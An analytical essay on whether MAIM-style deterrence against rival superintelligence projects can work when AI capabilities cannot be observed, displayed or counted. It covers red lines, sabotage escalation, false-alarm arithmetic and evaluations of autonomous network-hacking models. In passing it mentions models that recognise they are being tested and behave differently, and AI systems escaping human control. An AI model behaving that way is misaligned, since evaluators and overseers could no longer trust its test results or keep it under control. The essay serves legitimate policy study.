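# Deterrence when AI capabilities cannot be observed or counted

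## How deterrence works, and what MAIM proposes

Deterrence means persuading rivals not to act by making them expect that the act will fail or do them more harm than good. The modern theory developed during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to convince the other that a nuclear attack would ruin the attacker. Since 2025, strategists have argued over whether the same logic could restrain a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, makes the best-known proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival project that seeks sole control of superintelligence. But deterrence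 depends on what rivals believe about each other's strength and will, and outsiders can count missiles far more easily than they can judge what an AI system can do.

### The parts of a deterrent threat

A deterring state can try to change either of its rival's expectations. In deterrence by denial, it makes the act look likely to fail, for instance by arming an ally so that an invasion would stall. In deterrence by punishment, it threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, such as sanctions that would hurt an invader even after a victory. Both examples come from *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, which adds that strategists often regard believable denial as the steadier of the two. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, points out in his chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues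 (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that denial requires the rival to have something to lose by trying. A rival with almost nothing to lose has little reason not to try, however poor the odds.

Either kind of threat must be credible. The rival must believe that the deterring state can carry it out (MIRI calls this "capability") and is willing to do so despite the harm it would suffer itself.

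West Berlin in the Cold War shows how the parts of deterrence fit together. The Western garrison there, deep inside East Germany, could not have held off a Soviet assault, but its destruction would have triggered a larger response. *Credible Commitments*, a text on deterrence theory, explains that anyone invading Europe would have had to kill tens of thousands of American troops, and the United States would then have had to fight even if it cared little for Europe itself. American forces and missiles elsewhere gave the United States the means to respond, and the soldiers in Europe were evidence of its will to fight. They also made the red line, the act that would trigger the response, clear. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that nobody could misunderstand what the Berlin garrison was there to resist.

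Few red lines are that clear. According to MIRI, a good red line meets three conditions: the rival cannot reach the forbidden result without crossing it, the deterring state can detect the crossing, and both sides know where it is. Mueller notes that an explicit line makes a threat more believable, but the rival also learns how close it can safely come.

Schelling also argued that a threat deters only if the rival expects to be spared for obeying. "One more step and I shoot" must carry the unspoken promise "And if you stop I won't," which theorists call the assurance. The Berlin garrison confirmed this assurance daily by not shooting while the Soviets stayed out. Without an assurance, a threat can backfire, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has a strong reason to strike first. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book *The Art of Coercion*, Reid Pauly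 (2025) argues that the steps a state takes to make its threat more believable tend to make its assurance less believable. He studied pressure on the nuclear programs of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and found that governments gave way when they came to trust the assurance more, rather than when they came to fear the threat more. These are only four cases, and in all of them the target had to give up something it was already doing. Schelling called forcing such a change "compellence" and thought assurances were harder to convey there than in deterrence.

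### Mutual assured destruction as the model

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), two nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because either could still retaliate devastatingly after being attacked. This depends on what strategists call a secure second strike, which means that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack, in submarines or on mobile launchers for example, to destroy the attacker's cities. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a summary of an earlier book by Schelling, contrasts this with two gunslingers. Each will probably die if the other draws first, so each has a reason to shoot if he merely suspects that the other is about to draw, or that the other suspects the same of him. A secure second strike removes that reason, because shooting first no longer saves the shooter. Each side even benefits when the other is confident that its own weapons would survive.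 MAD also requires little intelligence gathering, because a potential attacker need only know that some warheads would get through, and the event that triggers retaliation is hard to miss.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, credits MAD with preventing nuclear war between the superpowers for four decades. This is partly guesswork, since we can't know what would have happened without MAD, but no other form of deterrence has a comparable record at comparable stakes.

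### What MAIM proposes

The case for MAIM begins with what a state would fear if a rival alone had superintelligence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at his center, restate it in a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). The rival could set superhuman scientists and engineers to work on missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any one weapon than on the pace of development. The rival would keep making and fielding breakthroughs faster than anyone could answer them, and one of those breakthroughs might cancel nuclear deterrence. Promises would not help; Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. A second fear is that the builder loses control of the system, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that powerful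 states will treat a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, and will sabotage the project if they can.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states can find and sabotage rival AI projects. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and too hot to hide easily underground, and most laboratories guard their secrets poorly. So MAIM is partly a forecast of what states will do anyway and partly a plan for making that sabotage less dangerous. Even the forecast assumes some knowledge of a rival's AI, since a state has to distinguish a project closing in on superintelligence from one that is merely ahead.

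The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. Espionage comes first, because a state must find a project before it can disrupt it. MIRI describes the later steps as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally broader hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. Most of these steps are deterrence by denial, since they aim to make the project fail, while the last is deterrence by punishment. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker show that it is serious before it does anything drastic. But to choose a step sensibly, a state must know how close the rival is to success, and after each attack it must estimate how much progress the rival has lost. A state that underestimates the rival's remaining progress will stop too early, and one that overestimates it may start a war over a project that had already stalled.

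MAIM's name echoes MAD, but the threat is different. Under MAD a state retaliates after it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it acts before the rival has attacked anyone, to keep the rival from gaining the power to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject criticisms that judge MAIM by whether retaliation is reliable or whether victims can identify their attackers, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a project no matter who would carry out the sabotage. They call the policy preemption and liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Mueller would class much of it as prevention. Preemption forestalls an imminent attack and may be lawful, while prevention removes a more distant danger and is usually unlawful. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance can itself be an act of war, which makes sabotage self-defense. Which description fits depends on how near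 the rival is to superintelligence, so the legal argument also requires an estimate of AI capability.

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, calls its main red line an intelligence recursion: fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. The paper treats this as the likeliest way for a small lead to become insurmountable, and also as a likely way to lose control. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing research with no humans involved. He expects a recursion to take months and to be visible from outside, which would leave rivals time to act. MIRI notes that the paper does not define the line precisely, and several critics doubt that anyone could monitor it. The line permits AI systems that help human researchers but not AI systems that have replaced them. Both can use the same buildings and chips, so to enforce the line,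 a state has to know which kind of research is going on inside a rival's data center.

In Schelling's terms, demanding that a rival not start a recursion is ordinary deterrence, because the rival complies by not acting. The MAIM proposal also calls for states to use the threat of sabotage to extract inspections, which is compellence. The rival must then do something, by some date and to some extent, and trust that the demands will end there.

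To keep the regime stable, Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to spell out the escalation ladder in advance, tie the threat of sabotage to concrete national security interests, talk continually about where the red lines lie, and eventually verify one another's conduct. They advise against hardening AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Leaving a project open to disruption reassures rivals that its owner cannot make a sudden bid for dominance. It is harder for rivals to assure a state that they will leave it alone if it stays behind the red lines. They can keep that promise only if they can tell whether it has done so, which again requires knowing what its AI can do and how the state is using it.

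MAIM's proponents have the modest goal of holding off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify more fully. They argue that MAIM would also be useful against a state that races anyway, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

### Whether an AI lead would bring dominance

MAIM makes sense only if leaders have good reason to fear a rival's lead, or at least do fear it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any state could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could stretch a gap of months into an unbridgeable one. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, accepts that such a gap could open but argues that it would matter less than people suppose. He makes this argument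 in a chapter of the same collection as Mueller's, and intends it to hold even for superintelligence.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion by anyone. Before 1945, the stronger side in a conflict between great powers could expect to win. Between nuclear powers, the weaker side can prevail by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, which it may do if it cares more about the stakes. Even explosive economic growth would not change this. A state with superintelligence would still need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defense.

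A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time. Fearon objects that thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work and that nobody could rehearse them. If a thousand independent steps each succeed 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is about 37 percent. A real plan could tolerate some failures, but a leader could not use a simulation to learn how many, because no test data exist. The defender can make the strike harder still by using decoys. Cyberattacks on command systems might paralyze an arsenal, but only temporarily, and states can isolate those systems from outside networks more rigorously than they do now.

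Fearon thinks perfect defense is even less likely. Missiles can change course at random, and no intelligence can predict those changes without information it lacks. If missiles could no longer get through, a desperate state could smuggle warheads into its enemy's cities. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

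This is a strong argument about conquest, and anyone who says that superintelligence would simply cancel nuclear deterrence has the burden of proof. But Fearon allows that AI could weaken existing second-strike forces until their owners adapted, and that the arms race to restore them would be dangerous. He excludes mass mind control by assumption. He takes no position on AI systems that escape human control, so the second of the two fears behind MAIM remains even if he is right about the first. His argument also applies only to states that have nuclear weapons.

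Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. Mueller argues that what decision-makers expect of AI progress and its consequences matters more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress or its actual consequences. The collection's editors connect this to Fearon's argument, saying that a disarming strike may be a technical fantasy, but fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could still set off a preventive attack. Fearon's reasoning does not rule this out. An attacker can never test its plan, and that uncertainty should restrain it, but the defender is not reassured because it cannot see how confident the attacker has become. In a crisis, the two sides begin to resemble the two gunslingers again, and Fearon himself considers mutual fear in a crisis a more likely danger than a planned first strike.

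Mueller does not think such attacks are bound to happen. Leaders rarely take large gambles knowingly, and China might prefer to let the United States go first and then copy its results. But he cites Japan in 1941 as a state that chose a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse, and he can imagine Chinese leaders reasoning the same way if they expected to lose decisively. He recommends, among other things, that a country in the lead avoid overselling what advanced AI will do for its military power, though he concedes that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to oversell it and get more attention than the government. This advice is hard to reconcile with MAIM, because a threat to attack another great power's data centers is believable only if leaders are convinced that a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable, and such leaders are also the most likely to attack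 too early.

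## Why AI capabilities are hard to observe, display and count

What leaders believe about a rival's AI depends on the evidence they can get, and skeptics of deterrence argue that this evidence is too poor. Their argument has four steps:

1. A threat deters only if the rival believes that the state making it is strong enough to carry it out.
2. Missiles support such beliefs, because states can photograph them, watch test flights and count launchers.
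3. Outsiders cannot see or count what an AI system can do in the same way, and its owner cannot easily show them.
4. States will therefore misjudge each other's AI, and deterrence that depends on AI capability will be weaker than nuclear deterrence.

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps calls nuclear systems "hardware-bound, visible, and countable". She says progress in AI lies instead in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, and developers can copy code, conceal it or disclose only what suits them. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that when states cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is meant for defense or attack, they assume the worst and arm themselves, which alarms the rival. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*,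 adds that opacity and secrecy make it especially hard for a state to signal its AI capabilities by revealing or brandishing them.

If a state threatens AI-run cyberattacks, its rival must believe that its AI can carry them out. If a state instead threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project, as under MAIM, it must assess the rival's AI itself. In both cases, the last step of the argument assumes that deterrence requires accurate beliefs. That is open to doubt, because overestimating a state's AI can deter a rival just as effectively as judging it correctly.

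### Observing a rival's progress

Outsiders mostly see proxies for capability, such as chips, buildings and electricity use. Capability can change while these proxies stay the same, because a developer may find a better algorithm, train a finished model further, or connect it to tools that let it run code and search for information. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives three reasons why even knowing exactly where the chips are would not be enough. One country may control a data center on another's soil, the same chips can do many kinds of work, and developers with better algorithms get more out of each chip.

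The usual example of a surprise is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that DeepSeek built it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American companies needed for their leading models. The company partly credited better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Anyone who ranked AI companies by their chips would have placed DeepSeek too low. Still, DeepSeek had released a preview of the model two months earlier, so some of the surprise came from inattention. Chips also still mattered after R1, because a company with the same algorithms and more chips could build a more capable model.

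Chips are easier to estimate. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the method in *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Its analysts check satellite images for finished buildings, spinning cooling-tower fans, water vapor above the towers and parked cars. They estimate the electricity supply from the cooling equipment and company disclosures, then convert it into computing capacity by assuming which Huawei chips are inside and how full the racks are. For August 2026, they estimated 170 megawatts and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about twice their figure for May.

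Epoch AI produced this detailed picture of one site without espionage, but whole countries are harder to assess. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm sells a competing estimate, so it has a reason to emphasize the disagreement.

### Displaying a capability without losing it

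A state could try to remove the uncertainty by showing what it has. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why this is hard for any military capability. War is costly, so some settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting, and Fearon asked why rational leaders would fail to find it. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. In this example, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent.

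Each side has reasons to mislead the other, which makes it hard for them to compare what they know and agree on the odds. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to protect a planned first strike. Boasts carry little information because, if a rival demanded less whenever it heard one, weak states would boast as much as strong ones and the rival would learn to ignore them all. A signal is informative only if it requires a sacrifice that a weaker state would be unwilling to make. Building weapons and mobilizing troops can be such signals.

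Fearon illustrates concealment with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced that it was stronger than Russia thought, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked. Fearon called this part of his theory plausible but conceded that nobody had yet worked out its logic.

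In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long study whether states in long peacetime rivalries reveal their military capabilities or keep them secret. Some capabilities work only while they are secret, because an adversary that learns of one may find a way to counter it. But an adversary that doesn't know about a capability won't be influenced by the real balance of power. Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to respond.

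A state that demonstrates its AI capabilities can lose some of the advantage they give it. If it published its training methods, a rival could copy them. If it used its AI to break into the rival's network, the rival could find and repair the flaw that let the system in. But an AI system that has found one flaw can probably find others, so the state might reveal one flaw to prove that it can find more, although the rival would still have to guess how many.

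Two American AI companies recently made a partial display of this kind. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The claim was more credible because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the finding two days earlier. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse: "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." The companies also brought forward their own move to newer encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they probably would not have done for a bluff.

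Developers can convince at least a friendly audience that a hidden capability exists without revealing the method. The British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Officials in Beijing or Moscow have no such channel and less reason to trust either government. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers, so the public knew that a capability existed but not how large it was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

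The disclosure also led the US National Security Agency to urge operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer encryption, and rival governments can follow the same advice. This suited the companies, which wanted to protect users and were not trying to deter anyone. But a state that hoped to use the weaknesses to deter a rival would have begun to lose its advantage as soon as it made such a disclosure.

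### Counting without a unit

Even a state with full access to a rival's laboratories would struggle to measure the AI capability there. Warheads differ in power and accuracy, but they can be counted, and negotiators have agreed on rules for counting weapons. Analysts can express computing hardware in H100 equivalents, as Epoch AI does, but they have no comparable unit for the capabilities that hardware produces.

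Recent tests by the British government's AI Security Institute show how awkward the substitutes for direct observation and counting are. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it, but the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

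A jump from never passing a test to always passing it leaves most of the difference between models unmeasured. The scores do not show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to passing or how much harder a network GPT-6.2 Astra could have beaten. The two Astra models tie, although one may be far better than the other. Once models pass a test every time, testers have to build a harder one, and scores on the two tests are not on the same scale. The AI Security Institute had already gone through this earlier in the year. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's previous simulation, of a small and weakly defended network.

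The results also depend on the test conditions. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A foreign government could read the score and still not know how the model would perform against a real network with people defending it.

More general units exist. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Brundage suggests, as part of a safety standard, measuring the dollar cost of drawing a dangerous capability out of a system and comparing it with the cost of creating that capability by other means. Such figures help compare systems on similar tasks, but they do not measure how much harm one state could do to another. Lonergan likens AI to electricity,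 which matters through the weapons and organizations it serves, and a measure of the model alone leaves those out.

### What developers do not know about their own systems

Fearon's account describes states that know their own strength and hide it, but AI developers often don't know how capable their models are. Lonergan points out that even the engineers who built a model struggle to trace how it reached a given output, so they discover much of what it can do by trying it. A test can miss an ability because the testers gave poor instructions, allowed too little time or left out a useful tool. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use.

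Competition makes AI capabilities harder to observe by shortening the tests. Brundage found in 2025 that companies typically described external testing that lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Specialists also misjudge how quickly capabilities advance. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the British institute had expected its network to hold out "for a lot longer".

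In Fearon's theory, two fully rational states that pooled their information would agree on the likely result of a war. But governments might still disagree about AI systems after sharing everything their laboratories knew, because nobody fully understands those systems. This ignorance could make both sides cautious, if each suspected that its own AI might perform poorly in a war. It could also lead each to fear the worst about the other's AI.

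### How much uncertainty deterrence can survive

States often misjudged nuclear forces as well, so the contrast with missiles is only partial. In the mid-1950s American analysts feared a "bomber gap", partly because the Soviet Union apparently flew the same aircraft past spectators more than once at an air show. Fears of a "missile gap" followed, as American estimates projected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned them out like sausages. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful ready to launch, and the United States was well ahead. Deterrence held throughout, so it cannot require an accurate count.

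However, spy planes and satellites corrected those errors within a few years because they could photograph bombers and missiles, which is not possible with an AI system's abilities. The years of error were also dangerous. Kreps blames deep uncertainty for the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. This probably overstates the role of uncertainty, since the superpowers had real conflicts of interest in all three places, but the period still suggests that deterrence is unreliable between states that misread each other.

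Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons and publishes no numbers, yet other governments take its arsenal seriously. They know what a nuclear weapon does, and that a few would be enough to destroy a country's largest cities. The arsenal did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israeli-held territory in 1973, though their aims were limited. A state could be as vague about an AI capability and still deter rivals if the capability were as well understood and as destructive, but no AI attack has yet shown leaders anything comparable. Such vagueness also helps only a state that threatens to use a capability, not one that has to judge a rival's progress, as states must under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

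Public releases are a better reason for optimism. Companies sell access to their models or publish the models themselves, and foreign governments can test them. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, counts the openness of leading Chinese firms as an advantage for American intelligence. But a release gives rivals only a minimum estimate of a developer's capabilities. The developer may have stronger models it has not released, and those matter most to a state that fears a surprise. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models, and the public heard of them only when governments and the companies chose to disclose them.

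AI may also improve intelligence work. Lonergan expects that reliable AI analysis would help states judge their rivals' capabilities and intentions, which would strengthen deterrence. But she also cites Edward Geist, who argues that AI could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

### Whether faster progress would reduce the danger

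Because of this uncertainty, Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. She favors developing AI faster to shorten this period, provided that governments and companies can follow each other's progress through evidence such as published evaluations and estimates of computing power. She also expects AGI to calm crises by simulating how a rival might interpret a given move.

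Brundage considers speed a danger in itself because it leads companies to cut corners on safety and security and leaves governments no time to work out rules. The Cold War balance took years of strategic thought, diplomacy and talks between militaries. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, so a rival's estimate of AI capabilities could be out of date before its leaders read it.

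Kreps's argument depends far more on visibility than on speed. The superpowers learned to coexist partly because they could watch each other's forces, even as they kept building new weapons. She admits that a state may lose out if it opens up while its rival stays secretive, and a faster race makes that loss more frightening. Reaching AGI would not end the uncertainty, because developers would keep improving their systems.

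In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long and uncertain interim. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The British institute's results, which went from a weakly defended network in April to a well-defended one by December, fit his pace better than hers. If he is right, the interim will be short even if nobody rushes, and states will have little time to develop the habits of disclosure that her argument requires.

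## Whether MAIM can work when rivals cannot see each other's progress

A state that relies on MAIM must assess a rival's AI before deciding whether to attack it. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI development and is able to sabotage it. Most critics of MAIM doubt that states could meet both conditions. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja answered the main objections, with mixed success.

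### Detecting a bid for dominance

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers, describes four obstacles to detecting a rival's progress. Chips and data centers are poor proxies for progress, as DeepSeek-R1 showed. Progress may come in bursts, so a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what it had achieved. Development is also spread out, with at least a dozen American laboratories by Arnold's count working on leading models, some at several sites, and he thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than Western ones. Finally, spying can itself cause a crisis, because a spy who can measure a laboratory's progress can usually steal its methods too.

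These obstacles lead to two kinds of error. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might overlook a powerful new architecture and do nothing. Arnold fears that states would worry more about the second error, because they might never recover from it. Each side might then attack early because it expected the other to do the same. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts the common assumption that great powers will recognize the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

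Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Even if nobody had proposed MAIM, states would be tempted to attack early and might attack by mistake. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their models. They think MAIM's escalation ladder and continual talks would reduce the danger.

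Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but it could make the problem worse. A developer that expects sabotage if it gets too far ahead has a reason to hide its progress, and Arnold points out that China could rationally spread false information to understate its own. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that a state that suspects hidden training might fire missiles at the wrong data center. They think racing also raises the risk of nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which risk is greater. To defend MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja need to show that it is safer than an unregulated race, but so far they have shown only that such a race would be dangerous.

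### A worked example of false alarms

An example with invented numbers shows how good the monitoring would have to be. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance. The watching state's monitoring catches 80 percent of real bids, but it also raises an alarm in 10 percent of cases where there is no bid. In 1,000 such situations, the watcher would catch 40 of the 50 real bids and get 95 false alarms from the other 950 situations. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, would be real.

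Now suppose that a successful bid would do the watcher 100 units of harm, while sabotage would do it 10 and works half the time. Sabotage prevents 50 units of harm on average if the bid is real and none if it is not, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real bid is above 20 percent. A rational watcher therefore strikes after every alarm, even though about seven in ten alarms are false. With no monitoring, it would have put the chance of a bid at 5 percent and left the rival alone, so in this example mediocre monitoring causes attacks that would not otherwise happen. For even half of its strikes to hit real bids, the watcher would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10 percent to about 4 percent.

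The rival makes its own calculation. Suppose that every alarm brings sabotage, which costs the rival 60, and that racing is worth 20 to it. If it races, it faces an 80 percent chance of sabotage and an expected loss of 48. If it holds back, a false alarm may still bring sabotage, for an expected loss of 6. Racing adds 42 to its expected losses and gains it only 20, so it holds back. In general, the threat deters this rival only if

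(detection rate − false-alarm rate) × 60 > 20.

If the watcher caught 50 percent of bids and raised false alarms in 40 percent of other cases, the left side would be only 6. The rival would race, because restraint would no longer keep it safe. As Schelling argued about assurance, a threat deters only if obeying it makes an attack much less likely. The watcher would also have little reason to carry out its threat, since an alarm would raise its estimate of the chance of a real bid only from 5 percent to about 6.

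If deterrence succeeds, real bids become rarer, so even with good monitoring, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. In the example with detection and false-alarm rates of 80 and 10 percent, once fewer than about 3 percent of situations involve a real bid, an alarm no longer justifies a strike. A rival that understood this could start racing again. To prevent that, the watcher would have to commit in advance to striking on evidence it would consider too weak when the time came.

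### Red lines that a rival can approach gradually

Monitoring also requires something definite to look for. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis, objects that AI systems will take over AI research gradually. A rival could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, and by the time AI had fully replaced human researchers, there would be almost no margin for error. An earlier red line would be hard to draw because a model built to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so states could not forbid the second ability without restricting the first. Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software flaws.

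Abecassis also argues that the plan to win inspections by threatening sabotage is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to respond unless it can tell when its rival has crossed the red line, and it may need inspections to tell. It could avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but he thinks this would be unprecedented, and governments have good reason to resist blackmail.

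Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, whereas Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion could last days or weeks. They also deny that red lines must be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Oscar Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be more aggressive if it were sure that nothing would. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival that misunderstood a red line would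 learn where it was from a first act of mild sabotage.

A watcher with months to respond could wait for a second alarm from an independent source. In the worked example, that alarm would raise the chance of a real bid from about 30 percent to about 77 percent, so waiting for it would avoid most mistaken strikes. The second alarm would add little if the rival was deceiving both sources, or if both sets of analysts made the same wrong assumption about the rival's chips. The watcher would also have to notice the recursion near its start, which is difficult if the start is gradual.

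The argument from ambiguity is weaker. A government knows when its power grid has failed and can see a foreign jet on radar, so the ambiguity is about how it will respond. Under MAIM, the government may not know whether there is anything to respond to. A vague threat that can restrain a rival expecting to be caught will do much less to restrain one that expects to stay hidden.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer to the problem that states need inspections to make credible threats, and threats to win inspections. States already spy on each other, so they could base their first threats on espionage and use those threats to win inspections later. This works if espionage alone can support a credible threat. Espionage may be good enough today because security at most laboratories is lax, but Arnold sees some signs that laboratories are tightening it.

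Whether MAIM can work also depends on how fast AI advances. Delaney notes that if progress is too fast, China may not notice an American bid in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. MAIM fits best between these extremes, when progress takes months or a few years. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects slower progress, with superintelligence emerging through many small steps at different times in different fields. He thinks discoveries will often take years to turn into practical advantages. If he is right, states would have no obvious moment to attack, but they would also have less reason to.

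### Whether rivals would believe the threat

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that support nuclear deterrence and argue that MAIM lacks most of them and may lack the rest. The features include an unmistakable trigger, a secure second strike, certainty about who attacked, weapons that are hard to lose control of, and a shared understanding of the situation. Sabotage of an AI project is much less certain to work than a nuclear strike, because the owner could rebuild a destroyed data center, move training elsewhere, or spread it over many sites.

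Abecassis adds that engineers who discover damage to a training run can return to an earlier saved version. He also notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy equipment, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He had raised this problem of scale in an earlier essay with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller.

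The saboteur would also have to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. In the worked example, if fear of retaliation doubled the watcher's loss from sabotage from 10 to 20, the watcher would act only when the chance of a real bid was above 40 percent, so a single alarm would not be enough.

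Rehman and his colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also object that a state loses its AI program whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Deterrence therefore depends partly on how much worse off sabotage would leave a state than restraint would. If that difference were 25 instead of 60 for the rival in the example, the rival would race even though the watcher's monitoring was fairly good. A threat to do wider damage would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also be more likely to start a war.

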